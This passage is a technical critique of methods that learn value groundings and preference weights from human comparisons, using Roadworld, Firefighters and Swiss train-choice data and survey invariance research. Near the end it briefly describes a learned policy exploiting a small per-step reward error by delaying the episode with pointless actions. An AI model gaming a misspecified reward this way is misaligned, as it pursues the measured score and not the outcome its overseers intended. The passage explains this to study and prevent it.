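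An algorithm that only chooses weights for two or three fixed reward functions usually can't make this mistake, because it can't add an arbitrary Φ. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still among them. This restriction protects the weights from some errors in the model of behaviour, but an error in the fixed grounding may exclude the true reward function.

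They also prove a more directly applicable result, that a small change in observed behaviour is certain to cause only a small change in the inferred reward if and only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. Roadworld doesn't meet this condition because its values are correlated. Agents with weights of 0.67 and 0.33 on efficiency had almost the same average scores, so a slight error in the record of their trips could change the inferred weights a lot.

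The temperature parameter is less of a worry. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong temperature doesn't affect the inferred ranking of policies, because the algorithm can compensate by scaling the whole reward function up or down. But if the algorithm fixes the sum of the weights at 1 from the start, it can't rescale the reward function during fitting, and a wrong temperature can distort the weights.

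### Why the usual margins of error are too narrow

Software for logistic regression reports a standard error for each weight, which indicates how much the weight would vary if the agent made a new set of choices. This calculation treats the scores as known, but in two-stage learning they are estimates, and a different set of comparisons would have given different scores. Econometricians call a predictor estimated in an earlier step a generated regressor, and have long known that the ordinary standard errors are generally too small when a regression uses one.

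If the comparisons and the choices are independent data, the two sources of variation add up:

total variance = variance from the choices + (sensitivity)² · variance from the grounding

Sensitivity is how much the weight changes when the grounding changes by one unit. Take the driver with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that the comparisons leave some doubt about whether efficiency contains any sustainability. The estimate of c is 0, with a standard error of 0.1. Near c = 0, the normalized weight on sustainability falls by 0.36 for each unit of c, so this doubt contributes 0.36 · 0.1 = 0.036. If the regression reports a standard error of 0.02, the correct one is

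√(0.02² + 0.036²) = 0.041

This is twice the reported figure. Observing the driver a hundred times as often would reduce the reported error to 0.002, but the true error would still be 0.036. For a small model, the Murphy-Topel correction, a standard tool in econometrics, calculates the missing part of the error from the first stage's standard errors, but it is hard to apply to a neural network with thousands of parameters.

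Averaging over many drivers doesn't correct an error in the grounding either. Chance variation in their choices cancels out, but the drivers all share one grounding, so the error tends to push all their weights in the same direction. A study of 1,000 drivers might report the average weight on sustainability with a tiny margin of error and still be off by 0.036 or more.

A driver's efficiency score is multiplied by the weight on efficiency before it is added to the predicted total, so an error in the score has no effect on the total if that weight is zero. The ordinary standard error is therefore still suitable for testing whether an agent ignores a value, as long as the scores for the other values are accurate.

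### Finding the faulty stage

When inferred weights look implausible, researchers can start by checking the grounding against one-value comparisons that the algorithm did not use for training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define coherence for any dataset of such comparisons, so researchers can calculate it on these held-out ones. Because they involve no weights, a low score suggests an error in the grounding or disagreement among the people who supplied the comparisons.

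Coherence can be fairly high even when the weights are wrong. Suppose the differences between routes are normally distributed, with the same spread for both values and no correlation between them. The leak with c = 0.5 moved the weights from 60:40 to 86:14, but the efficiency score would still have a coherence of about 85%. If the correlation between the values were 0.6, coherence would be about 90%, and the error in the weights would be just as large.

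Pairs chosen for the purpose are more informative than random ones:

- To detect a leak, researchers can compare routes with equal travel times and different fuel use. The learned efficiency scores should be equal. If a fuel difference of 0.8 produces an efficiency gap of 0.4, c is 0.5.
- To detect a constant added to each step, they can compare routes that experts consider equally efficient but that differ in the number of stretches.
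- To detect a missing feature, they can look for routes that are identical in the data but that people don't regard as equally comfortable.

Another approach is to replace one part of the model and keep the rest. In simulations, where the true weights are known, this clearly separates the two stages. The table combines results from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, all obtained with the learned grounding.

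| Weights | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| True | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |
| Inferred | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |

In Roadworld, the errors appear only with the inferred weights, so they come from the second stage. The errors in Firefighters come from the grounding, since they appear even with the true weights.

Researchers studying real people have no true grounding to substitute, but they can use one learned from a different group of experts, or a formula written by hand, and infer the weights again from the same choices. If the weights change considerably, at least one of the groundings has an error that affects them. Regressing one set of scores on the other gives an estimate of M, whose off-diagonal entries show which values are mixed into the scores for other values. If the weights hardly change and the predictions are poor with both groundings, the problem may be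 the model of behaviour, the assumption that values combine linearly, or a flaw that both groundings share, such as a missing feature.

Resampling measures how much each stage contributes to the uncertainty. Researchers draw comparisons at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and relearn the grounding from them. They then resample the agent's choices, infer the weights, and repeat the whole procedure perhaps 200 times. The spread of the results gives a more realistic margin of error than the regression's own estimate. If several answers come from the same expert, researchers should resample experts instead of single answers, because one person's answers tend to share quirks.

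Repeating the resampling with one dataset held fixed shows where the spread comes from. In the example above, the grounding accounts for about three quarters of the variance, so the next round of data collection should gather comparisons instead of choices. The main drawback is that the networks must be retrained each time, which is manageable for a network as small as the one in Firefighters but not for a very large one. Resampling also can't reveal a mistake that nearly all the experts make. If they all count fuel as part of efficiency, every resample will contain the same error, and the weights will be consistently wrong.

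## When people mean different things by the same value

A grounding can be right for most people but wrong for someone who understands one of the values differently. An algorithm that applies a fixed grounding to that person's choices can adjust only the weights, so it records their different understanding of the value as a difference in priorities.

### A traveller who dislikes changing trains

Suppose a shared grounding scores the comfort of a train journey by how short the waits between trains are. For one traveller, comfort instead means having few changes. The traveller gives comfort in this sense a weight of 0.7 and cost efficiency a weight of 0.3, and chooses many times between two journeys that differ by one point each on waits, changes and cost. The three differences are unrelated, so the journey with fewer changes is equally likely to have the longer or the shorter waits. With a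 temperature of 0.5, the traveller chooses as follows:

| Journey, compared with the alternative | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|
| Fewer changes, cheaper | 0.88 |
| Fewer changes, more expensive | 0.69 |
| More changes, cheaper | 0.31 |
| More changes, more expensive | 0.12 |

Overall, the traveller takes the journey with fewer changes 79% of the time, the cheaper one 60% and the one with shorter waits 50%. A logistic regression on the shared scores therefore shows no effect of comfort, and the inferred weights are 0 for comfort and 1 for cost. The inferred temperature is about 2.6 instead of 0.5. By these estimates, the traveller cares only about cost and chooses rather erratically, so an app that relied on the weights would recommend the cheapest journey even if it had three changes.

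The result is less extreme if journeys with short waits also tend to have few changes. If r is the correlation between the two, both vary equally and neither is related to cost, a least-squares fit gives

inferred weight on comfort = 0.7 · r / (0.7 · r + 0.3)

With r = 0.5, the weight is 0.54. In the Swiss train data, the interval between trains and the number of changes favoured the same route in about 72% of choices, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.44 and a weight of 0.51. The weight cannot go below zero, even if r is negative.

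### Arguments for and against one grounding

The main reason for using one grounding is comparability, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also argue in their 2025 work on societies that shared meanings are common. They describe morality as universal yet culturally variable, and draw on a sociological tradition, including Durkheim and Parsons, that studies how societies pass on their values through socialization. On this view, people grow up surrounded by the same values and decide which to endorse, so they take the meanings from society and differ mostly in how much weight they give each value.

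Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use medicine as their standard example of a field with near-agreement, but the evidence for this is thin. In support, their 2026 paper on societies cites the questionnaire study by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which reports no answers. That study could test the assumption once the answers are in, because three people judge every case.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves give fairness as a counterexample. Depending on the context, it can mean a balance of give and take or an equal distribution of workload. If Ana covered two of Ben's shifts last month, a roster on which Ben now works two extra shifts is fair in the first sense but unfair to someone who wants equal workloads every month. If the shared grounding follows the second reading, a colleague who cares deeply about returning favours will keep choosing rosters with low fairness scores, and the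 algorithm will assign no weight to fairness for that colleague.

The researchers also concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. They require people's understandings to be diverse but "not incompatible", but this condition doesn't specify how much diversity one grounding can represent.

The problem also affects groups. The 2025 method sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights, but all clusters use the same grounding. Travellers who dislike changing trains could therefore end up in the same cluster as people who care only about price.

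### Coherence and what it hides

Coherence is supposed to show whether a shared grounding is acceptable. For n agents and a value v, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define it as

coherence(v) = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

where dⱼ is the share of agent j's comparisons on v that the grounding gets wrong. A comparison counts as wrong if the grounding prefers the other option. If the agent called the options equal, their scores must be exactly equal too. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over all values. Every agent counts equally, however many comparisons they supplied.

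Suppose 90 travellers understand comfort as short waits and 10 as few changes, and that waits and changes are again unrelated. A grounding based on waits reproduces all the comparisons of the 90 and half of those of the 10, so its coherence for comfort is 95%. If it is perfect for time and cost, its overall coherence is 98%, even though its comfort scores are no better than chance for one traveller in ten. A grounding that got 5% of everybody's comfort comparisons wrong would also have 95% coherence for comfort, but it would be much fairer.

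Learning also favours the majority. Where the two readings conflict, following the 10 would reduce coherence nine times as much as following the 90, so an algorithm that maximises coherence gains nothing by compromising.

If a minority with its own understanding of a value lowered coherence by five points, the shortfall would be hard to notice, because ordinary learning error can be larger. In their 2026 tests, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated societies whose members all shared one grounding, and their algorithm still reached an average coherence of only 75% to 97%, depending on the value.

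Measuring coherence separately for each agent would be much more informative. If a traveller supplies 40 comparisons, a grounding with an error rate of 5% should get about two wrong, but it would get about 20 wrong for a traveller who means something unrelated by comfort. A histogram of these error rates would show whether the errors are spread evenly across travellers or concentrated in a group. This requires each traveller's one-value answers, which the Swiss train experiment lacked.

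### How survey researchers test for shared meaning

The 2026 paper on societies cites the World Values Survey as evidence that people in different countries give values different importance. Survey researchers are more cautious about such comparisons, because people in different countries may also understand the questions differently. A questionnaire that measures the same thing in every group has what they call measurement invariance.

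Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested it with answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries that took part in the European Social Survey. The questionnaire is based on Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It consists of 21 short portraits, for example of a person who likes to think up new ideas, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. The statistical model for each portrait is roughly

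answer = intercept + loading · importance of the value + error

The researchers test three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same portraits measure the same values in every country.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If a portrait has a loading of 1 in one country and 0.5 in another, the same difference in importance changes the answer half as much in the second country. Equal loadings are a necessary condition for equal meaning.
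- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If people in one country tend to rate themselves half a point closer to a portrait at every level of importance, its average will be half a point higher there even if the value matters equally in both countries.

Only scalar invariance justifies comparing average priorities. Without it, a comparison between two countries may show a false difference or hide a real one.

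The ten values were too closely correlated to separate, so Davidov and colleagues merged three pairs, such as power with achievement, and continued with seven. They also had to let four portraits count towards a second value. The model with equal loadings then fitted about as well as the one without, with a comparative fit index of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding equal intercepts lowered the index to 0.82. *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons*, a review of these methods, gives a common rule of thumb that the drop should be less than 0.01. Davidov and colleagues concluded that the seven values probably have the same meaning in all 20 countries, but that researchers should not compare the values' average importance across all of them at once.

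These results are mixed for a shared grounding. Europeans seem to understand broad values in similar ways, but the comparison of their priorities still failed. Unequal intercepts can come from differences in meaning, but according to the review, they may also reflect how each country runs its survey. In the 2002–3 data, almost all respondents in Finland and Sweden returned the values questionnaire by post, while most people elsewhere completed it with an interviewer present.

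The surveys also concern values in the abstract. Two people can agree on what security means in general but disagree about which route home is more secure. So agreement in a survey is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than agreement on comparisons within the domain.

### What partial invariance permits

Researchers can still compare some groups on some values if they find partial scalar invariance, which requires at least two portraits per value to have equal intercepts across groups and lets the others differ. Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts of five portraits differ between Denmark and Spain, and could then compare the two countries on all seven values. On the six-point scale, security was 0.91 points more important to Spaniards, and hedonism was 0.40 points more important to Danes. Danes and Belgians were also comparable on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards were comparable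 on only five. Researchers therefore have to test comparability for each pair of groups and each value.

Newer questionnaires do somewhat better. *The cross national invariance properties of a new scale* (2014) tested one with 19 narrower values in eight countries. In almost all the countries, loadings were equal for all 19 values and intercepts were equal for 10. People may be more likely to understand a value in the same way when it is more specific, which would be a reason to prefer labels such as "few changes" to "comfort".

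Meanings can also change over time. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* analysed 374,565 responses to the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once had equal loadings over time. A grounding that fits a society today may therefore need rechecking in a few years, even if the population stays the same.

The same approach could work for learned weights. If travellers mean the same thing by time and cost but not by comfort, a researcher can leave comfort out and compare the ratio of their weights on time and cost. For the traveller who dislikes changes, the misread comfort score would shrink the coefficients for time and cost by roughly the same factor, so their ratio would be nearly unaffected. The weights themselves would not be comparable, since they sum to 1 and an error in one changes the others. The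 ratio would be unreliable too if the number of changes were related to time or cost, for example because journeys with few changes tend to be faster.

### Weights that depend on the context

People's choices can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose letting an agent's weights depend on the context, such as whether a trip is for leisure or business. The total for an option e in context c becomes

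total(c, e) = w₁(c) · A₁(e) + … + wₘ(c) · Aₘ(e)

The proposed system has two modules. Everyone shares the first, which learns the alignment functions from the features of the options. The second is specific to each agent and turns features of the context into weights. Training gives priority to the experts' comparisons on a single value, then fits the agents' choices.

A very flexible second module could give a traveller different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. To prevent this, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest limiting the number of contexts, for instance with clustering or readable rules. One such rule might come from an example in the 2026 article, where a driver who usually favours efficiency switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. The proposal is a short abstract without experiments.

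Context-dependent weights make the model more realistic, but they can also hide a change in what a value means. Suppose a traveller always gives comfort a weight of 0.7, but understands it as short waits on holiday and as few changes on business trips, when they want to work undisturbed. If the model defines comfort by waits, the estimated weight would be 0.7 on holiday and 0 on business. It would then seem reasonable to conclude, wrongly, that the traveller doesn't care about comfort on business trips. A model with only one set of weights would at least fit badly, which might prompt someone to investigate.

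### Telling a change of weight from a change of meaning

Asking the same person to compare journeys on comfort alone gives the most direct evidence of whether the meaning of comfort has changed for them or only its weight. Their answers change if the meaning has changed, but stay the same if only the weight has, even though their overall choices change.

The context proposal can't make this distinction, because experts make its one-value comparisons and the agents make only the overall choices. The data in the 2026 paper on societies would be suitable, because each agent compares the same pairs of trajectories overall and on every value, according to its own understanding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a separate grounding for each agent, but their algorithm learns a single grounding from all the agents' comparisons.

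Choices alone can give a clue about what someone means by a value when that value depends on several features. Suppose that on leisure trips a traveller gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and cost a weight of 0.6, and that comfort depends equally on waits and changes. The table shows how strongly each feature affects the traveller's choices, and two ways business trips might differ.

| Situation | Waits | Changes | Cost |
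|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Business, if comfort has a weight of 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Business, if comfort means only few changes | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Changing the weight travellers give to comfort scales the effects of waits and transfers on their choices in the same proportion, whereas changing what they mean by comfort alters the ratio between those effects. To use this difference as a test, a researcher has to fit the choices to the features directly instead of to a comfort score that already combines them. The test fails if a feature also matters for another value. For instance, if travellers see transfers as a risk to punctuality, caring more about punctuality would also alter the ratio.

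Answers about a single value aren't fully reliable either. Someone who has come to prefer direct trains for other reasons may start calling them more comfortable, so a change in weight would look like a change in meaning. Davidov and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question, as an additional check. For our traveller, one question about what makes a journey comfortable might be enough.

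If meanings differ, the obvious remedy is to learn more than one grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list groundings for individual agents as future work in all three of their papers on societies and contexts. A separate network for every person would need many comparisons from each person, and the networks would lack the common scale that makes weights comparable. A compromise would be to group people by their one-value answers, learn one grounding per group, and then infer weights. Researchers could compare weights freely within a group, but between groups they could compare only the values on which the groundings agree and use the same units, much as Davidov and colleagues did with Belgium and Spain.

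## Learning groundings and weights together

A grounding can reproduce every comparison about a single value even when no weights combined with it explain an agent's overall choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with three options and two values in the supplement to their 2025 paper on societies. The agent ranks the options a, c, b from highest to lowest on the first value and in the reverse order on the second. Both groundings in the table reproduce these rankings.

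| Option | First grounding | Second grounding |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| c | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

The groundings differ only in c's score on the second value. Overall, the agent ranks a first, b second and c last. With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right order. With the second grounding, no weights can produce this order. Ranking a above b requires w₁ > w₂, and ranking b above c requires

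w₂ > 0.3 · w₁ + 0.7 · w₂

Subtracting 0.7 · w₂ from both sides and dividing by 0.3 gives w₂ > w₁, which contradicts the first condition.

Two-stage learning can run into this problem because both groundings have perfect coherence, so nothing in the first stage favours one over the other. If the algorithm learns the second grounding, it can't explain the agent's ranking later, however many choices it observes. Joint learning can use the overall ranking to choose between the two.

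### What the overall ranking adds

Suppose c scores p on the first value and q on the second. The same steps show that suitable weights exist only if p + q is less than 1. The agent's overall ranking therefore reveals that c is a poor compromise between a and b, which the one-value rankings do not reveal.

The problem arises only when the comparisons record which alternative ranks higher but not by how much. With exact graded labels, the label for b over c on the second value would be 0.67 under the first grounding and 0.57 under the second. The one-value comparisons alone would be enough to identify the right grounding, and two-stage learning would work.

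The contradiction also depends on linear weights. An agent who squared each score before weighting it could have this ranking even under the second grounding, because weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25. Squaring doesn't change the order of the options on either value, so the squared scores are another grounding that fits the comparisons.

Joint learning doesn't determine c's scores, because any p and q that add up to less than 1 fit perfectly. It can also make the weights less certain. If the first grounding is correct and stays fixed, w₁ must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If the algorithm can lower both of c's scores to 0.05, w₁ can be as high as 0.95 with a perfect fit.

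A second agent might rank c first, which requires p + q to be greater than 1. No shared grounding with linear weights can then represent both agents, so joint learning must misrepresent at least one of them.

### A problem with two levels

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turn the idea into an optimization problem with two levels. The lower level finds the groundings with the highest possible coherence, the share of one-value comparisons a grounding reproduces. The upper level chooses among these groundings, together with the weights, to fit the agents' overall choices as well as possible. For a single set of weights, the problem is

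maximise representativeness(w, G), where G must have maximal coherence

Overall choices therefore can't override the one-value comparisons, but they can settle what those comparisons leave open, such as how far apart two scores should be or how to rank two options that nobody compared.

Two-stage learning picks one grounding with maximal coherence and then looks for weights. The two-level method can also use that grounding, so its best solution always fits the same choices at least as well. A better fit alone is therefore less informative than how large the improvement is, whether it extends to new choices, and whether the weights are closer to the true ones.

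When agents fall into several groups, each with its own weights, more groups will usually fit better. The 2025 formulation discourages redundant groups by maximising

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

where conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. If two groups had the same preferences, conciseness would be zero. The ratio is an adaptation of the Dunn index, a standard measure of how well a method has separated data into clusters.

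### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts with a neural network for the grounding, which outputs one score per value, and with trial weights for each group. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It assigns every agent to the group whose weights best reproduce that agent's choices.
2. It adjusts the network and the weights to reduce the loss below.
3. For each value, it compares the current coherence with the highest it has reached so far. If coherence has fallen, it raises the penalty λ for that value. If coherence is still at its highest, it lets the penalty decline slightly.

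loss = choice loss − separation + λ₁ · L₁ + … + λₘ · Lₘ

The choice loss measures how badly the weighted totals predict the agents' overall choices, and Lᵢ measures how badly the scores for value i predict the one-value comparisons. Both are cross-entropy losses. Separation measures how different the predictions of the most similar groups are, and applies only if there is more than one group. (The equation in the paper has a minus sign before the penalties, but the 2026 pseudocode has the plus sign that the method needs.)

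Joint learning differs from two-stage learning in step 2, where the choice loss changes the scores as well as the weights. With the second grounding from the example and trial weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the totals are 0.55 for a, 0.45 for b and 0.48 for c, so c is wrongly ahead of b. Reducing the choice loss lowers both of c's scores. Once they have fallen to 0.25 and 0.65, c's total is 0.43 and the overall order is right. The ranking on each value stays the same, so the penalties don't rise. If further steps pushed c below b on the first value, coherence would fall, λ₁ would rise, and later steps would push c back up.

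Nobody knows the highest possible coherence in advance, so the algorithm uses the best result so far as its target. It penalizes errors increasingly heavily to protect coherence, but this doesn't guarantee that coherence reaches its maximum.

Alternating between assigning agents and adjusting weights can also get stuck on a poor solution, because the groups and their weights adapt to each other early on. To reduce this risk, the algorithm keeps a small set of candidate solutions. It repeatedly picks one, favouring the better ones, sometimes adds or removes a group or adds noise to the parameters, and then improves the candidate with the steps above. This makes a good solution more likely, but the algorithm may still miss the best one.

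### One set of weights for Swiss train travellers

The researchers tested the method on the Swiss train data, in which 388 travellers each made nine hypothetical choices. Apollo's *Dataset of route choice*, from the documentation of a choice-modelling package, describes a survey in which people chose between two journeys, each with a stated travel time, cost, headway (the interval between trains) and number of changes.

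The variables that Apollo lists include no judgements about single values, so the one-value comparisons reflect only the researchers' own rules for these attributes.

The table shows the results of four methods with a single set of weights for all travellers. Coherence and weights are in the order time, cost, comfort.

| Method | Representativeness | Coherence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage learning | 0.750 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | Not reported |
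| Joint learning with rising penalties | 0.807 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Joint learning with penalties fixed at 0.01 | 0.895 | 0.642, 0.899, 0.949 | 0.154, 0.349, 0.497 |
| Reward model without values | 0.964 | About 0.5 or lower | None |

The first two rows compare two-stage and joint learning most directly. Joint learning reproduced about 200 more of the 3,492 choices, or roughly one more for every two travellers, without losing any coherence. The difference is much larger than the variation between repetitions, which had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005.

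The two-stage method did worse even though the researchers trained each of its stages for 20,000 steps and the joint method for only 5,000, so too little training doesn't explain the result. But longer training doesn't necessarily help with yes-or-no labels, because the gaps between scores keep growing. The first stage may have turned small differences in time or cost into large ones, which the second stage couldn't change.

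The researchers could have avoided this by using minutes and francs directly as scores for time and cost and inferring only the weights. Instead, they reduced these exact numbers to yes-or-no answers. Without that baseline, it's unclear whether the two-stage method did worse because it learned the grounding first or because the labels it learned from omitted the sizes of the differences.

The two-stage weights are also missing, so the results show that joint learning fitted the choices better, but not that it produced better weights. The second stage might have given travellers a plausible mix of priorities even though it reproduced fewer choices.

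### Fit to the same choices

The paper describes no held-out choices for the train study, so the figures for representativeness appear to measure how well each method reproduced the choices it had learned from. The second stage of two-stage learning can adjust only two free weights, while the joint method can also adjust three networks, each with hidden layers of 16, 24 and 16 units, which together have about 2,700 parameters. Some of the joint method's improvement could therefore come from memorising individual choices.

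The 96% for the reward model without values deserves particular suspicion. Apollo's *MMNL preference space output* (2025) reports the results of a mixed logit model, a standard choice model in which tastes vary between people, for the same 3,492 choices. It has only eight parameters. From its log-likelihood of −1,445.69, the typical probability it gives to the choice a traveller made is

exp(−1,445.69 / 3,492) = 0.66

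The probability a model gives the right choice isn't the same as its share of correct predictions, since a probability of 0.66 is enough to predict that choice correctly. Even so, the result suggests considerable differences between travellers or randomness in their choices. It would be surprising if one reward function shared by everyone could predict 96% of new choices.

Memorisation could therefore explain part of the gap between 96% and 81%, which the researchers attributed to complex preferences. Fitting all four methods to some travellers' choices and testing them on others would show how much of the gap remains.

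### Why comfort received almost all the weight

The joint method gave almost no weight to time or cost. Taken literally, this would mean that the average traveller ignores how long a journey takes and its price.

Apollo's model gives a different picture. For the median traveller, avoiding one change is worth about 14 minutes of travel time or 5 francs, and saving an hour is worth about 23 francs. Suppose one journey has one change fewer than another and a headway of 15 minutes instead of 30, but costs 10 francs more. A traveller with the median coefficients would take the cheaper journey with a probability of 71%. A model that considers only comfort would predict the opposite. (Apollo's model assumes that nobody likes longer or more expensive journeys, but it could have put these coefficients close to zero, and it didn't.)

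The researchers suspect that comfort won because their rule for comfort left 28% of cases undecided. The algorithm could rank the journeys in those cases in whichever way best fitted the travellers' choices, but it had no such freedom when comparing journeys on time and cost.

The network for comfort also received all four attributes as inputs, including travel time and price. If travellers tended to choose the cheaper journey in the open cases, the network could learn to score cheaper journeys as more comfortable in those cases. Coherence would stay at 100%, because the network would still get the labelled comparisons right. The comfort scores would then contain hidden information about price, which machine-learning researchers call "leakage".

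The open cases can't fully explain the model's 80.7% overall accuracy, however. Even if the model followed the comfort score and predicted every open case correctly, it would have to be right in 73% of the other cases to reach that figure. Travellers therefore usually chose the journey that the researchers' rule classed as more comfortable.

But the open cases could explain the entire advantage over two-stage learning. Joint learning reproduced about 200 more choices overall, so getting an additional fifth of the roughly 980 open cases right would be enough. Reporting representativeness separately for open and labelled cases would test this. Asking travellers which option in each open pair they find more comfortable would be a better test.

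The weight of 0.99 is also hard to interpret because yes-or-no labels don't give the values a common unit. If the network for cost had produced scores a hundred times larger, a weight of 0.01 would have been enough to make cost important.

### What happens without rising penalties

To test whether the penalties were necessary, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues kept them at their initial value of 0.01. Representativeness rose from 0.807 to 0.895, and the weights became much more balanced, at 0.154 for time, 0.349 for cost and 0.497 for comfort.

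These weights look more plausible than 0, 0 and 0.99, but the scores they apply to no longer mean quite the same thing. The score for time agreed with actual travel times in only 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get about half right, so its weight of 0.154 is weak evidence of how much travellers care about saving time. The scores for cost and comfort kept more of their meaning, with coherence of 90% and 95%.

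The experiment shows that the rising penalties improve coherence, which fell from an average of 100% to 83% when the penalties were held constant. It doesn't show which weights are closer to the truth. It also doesn't test the researchers' suspicion about the open comfort cases, because holding the penalties constant loosened the constraints on all three values at once.

An engineer could get a result between these two by capping the penalties. That might be reasonable when the one-value comparisons contain mistakes, because maximizing coherence then forces the grounding to reproduce them. The train data had no such noise because a formula generated the labels.

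### Three groups of travellers

The researchers also let the algorithm divide travellers into groups. With three groups, average representativeness rose to 0.845 and coherence stayed at 1.0. The weights were again in the order time, cost, comfort.

| Average size | Weights | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 |
| 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 |
| 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 |

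The groups differ in ways that make sense. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the group that cared most about cost, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, so this is some independent evidence that the groups reflect real differences. The evidence is modest for the cost group, because 16% of its 38 people is only about six shoppers.

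The researchers' choice of three groups was partly a judgement call. The Dunn index was best with two, but two groups raised representativeness only from 0.807 to 0.815, so they preferred three. The algorithm couldn't determine the number of groups, because it always used as many as they allowed.

Assigning each traveller to the best-fitting group also improves the fit automatically, particularly with only nine choices per person. *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) examined similar models that divide people into classes or let their tastes vary continuously. In two case studies, the better fit of these models did not improve forecasts, except when the predictions used conditional distributions, which take a person's observed choices into account. The Swiss groups might therefore help predict further choices by the same travellers, but there is less reason to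 expect an improvement for new ones.

### Extending the method to chains of decisions

In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended joint learning to trajectories and added repeated queries. A reward function that ranks a fixed set of trajectories well can still be wrong about others. An agent that maximises the learned reward may find trajectories that look excellent only because of such errors. The new algorithm therefore keeps asking about the behaviour that its current rewards produce:

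1. It learns an initial grounding, groups and weights from stored comparisons, until coherence and representativeness reach 85%.
2. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes weights as an input, so that one network can act for every group.
3. At regular intervals, it asks a random selection of agents to compare pairs of trajectories from its recent experience. Each agent compares them overall and on every value.
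4. It updates the grounding, weights and groups with the new answers, recalculates the rewards of past experiences, and continues training the policy.

The supplement describes several changes to the joint procedure. Each update can raise only the penalty for the value furthest below its best coherence. The algorithm merges groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. It also replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, which stops the gaps between scores from growing without limit. For any single pair, the loss is now smallest at a gap of about 2.2. This target is the same for slight and strong preferences, so the labels still contain no information about the size of a difference.

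The researchers tested the algorithm in two simulated environments. Firefighters had 15 agents with five different value systems among them. The Multivalued Car environment, in which a car drives through a grid of roads, had 28 agents with 14 value systems among them. Its values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy areas).

Each agent supplied 200 overall comparisons and 200 for each value. Half served as training data and half as a test set, so this study, unlike the train study, measured performance on new comparisons.

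### Results on held-out comparisons

The researchers compared the new algorithm with their earlier method, which uses only the stored comparisons, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm. PbMORL also learns several reward functions through repeated queries, but it asks for preferences under many different weightings instead of asking particular agents about their own. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report these averages over ten runs:

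| Environment and method | Representativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters** | | Professionalism, proximity |
| Stored comparisons only | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 |
| Joint learning with queries | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 |
| **Multivalued Car** | | Achievement, safety, comfort |
| Stored comparisons only | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 |
| PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 |
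| Joint learning with queries | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 |

The new algorithm had the highest average on every measure, although its lead over PbMORL on achievement was negligible. Coherence improved most for safety, by 13 points over PbMORL. The researchers attribute the better coherence to their algorithm explicitly optimising it.

In the car environment, the algorithm reached 91% representativeness but only 75% coherence for comfort. It can therefore predict overall preferences well without having learned every value correctly, even when it gives priority to coherence.

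The policies' scores show why repeated queries might be necessary. In Firefighters, the method with stored comparisons predicted 91.5% of held-out preferences, but for at least one weighting, the policies trained on its rewards scored about 47 points below the best true policy. The best true policy scores between about 4 and 8, so their total was near −40, close to the −50 an agent would get for 50 pointless actions. With repeated queries, the corresponding gap was 0.17, compared with 1.24 for PbMORL.

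A constant error in the reward for each step could have caused this failure. In this version of Firefighters, a good trajectory ends after about ten steps, when the fire is out and everyone is safe. If the learned reward were slightly too high at every step, a policy could score better by delaying the end with pointless actions. Comparisons between ordinary trajectories might barely reveal this error, but asking about the policy's own trajectories would expose it quickly.

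### The cost of the queries and the missing comparison

The new algorithm received far more data than the earlier method. According to the settings in the supplement, the Firefighters run had 400 rounds of queries, each with 11 agents and 300 pairs of trajectories. That makes 1.32 million comparisons, an average of 88,000 for each of the 15 agents. Each comparison required three answers, one overall and one for each value. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about 370 hours to do one agent's share.

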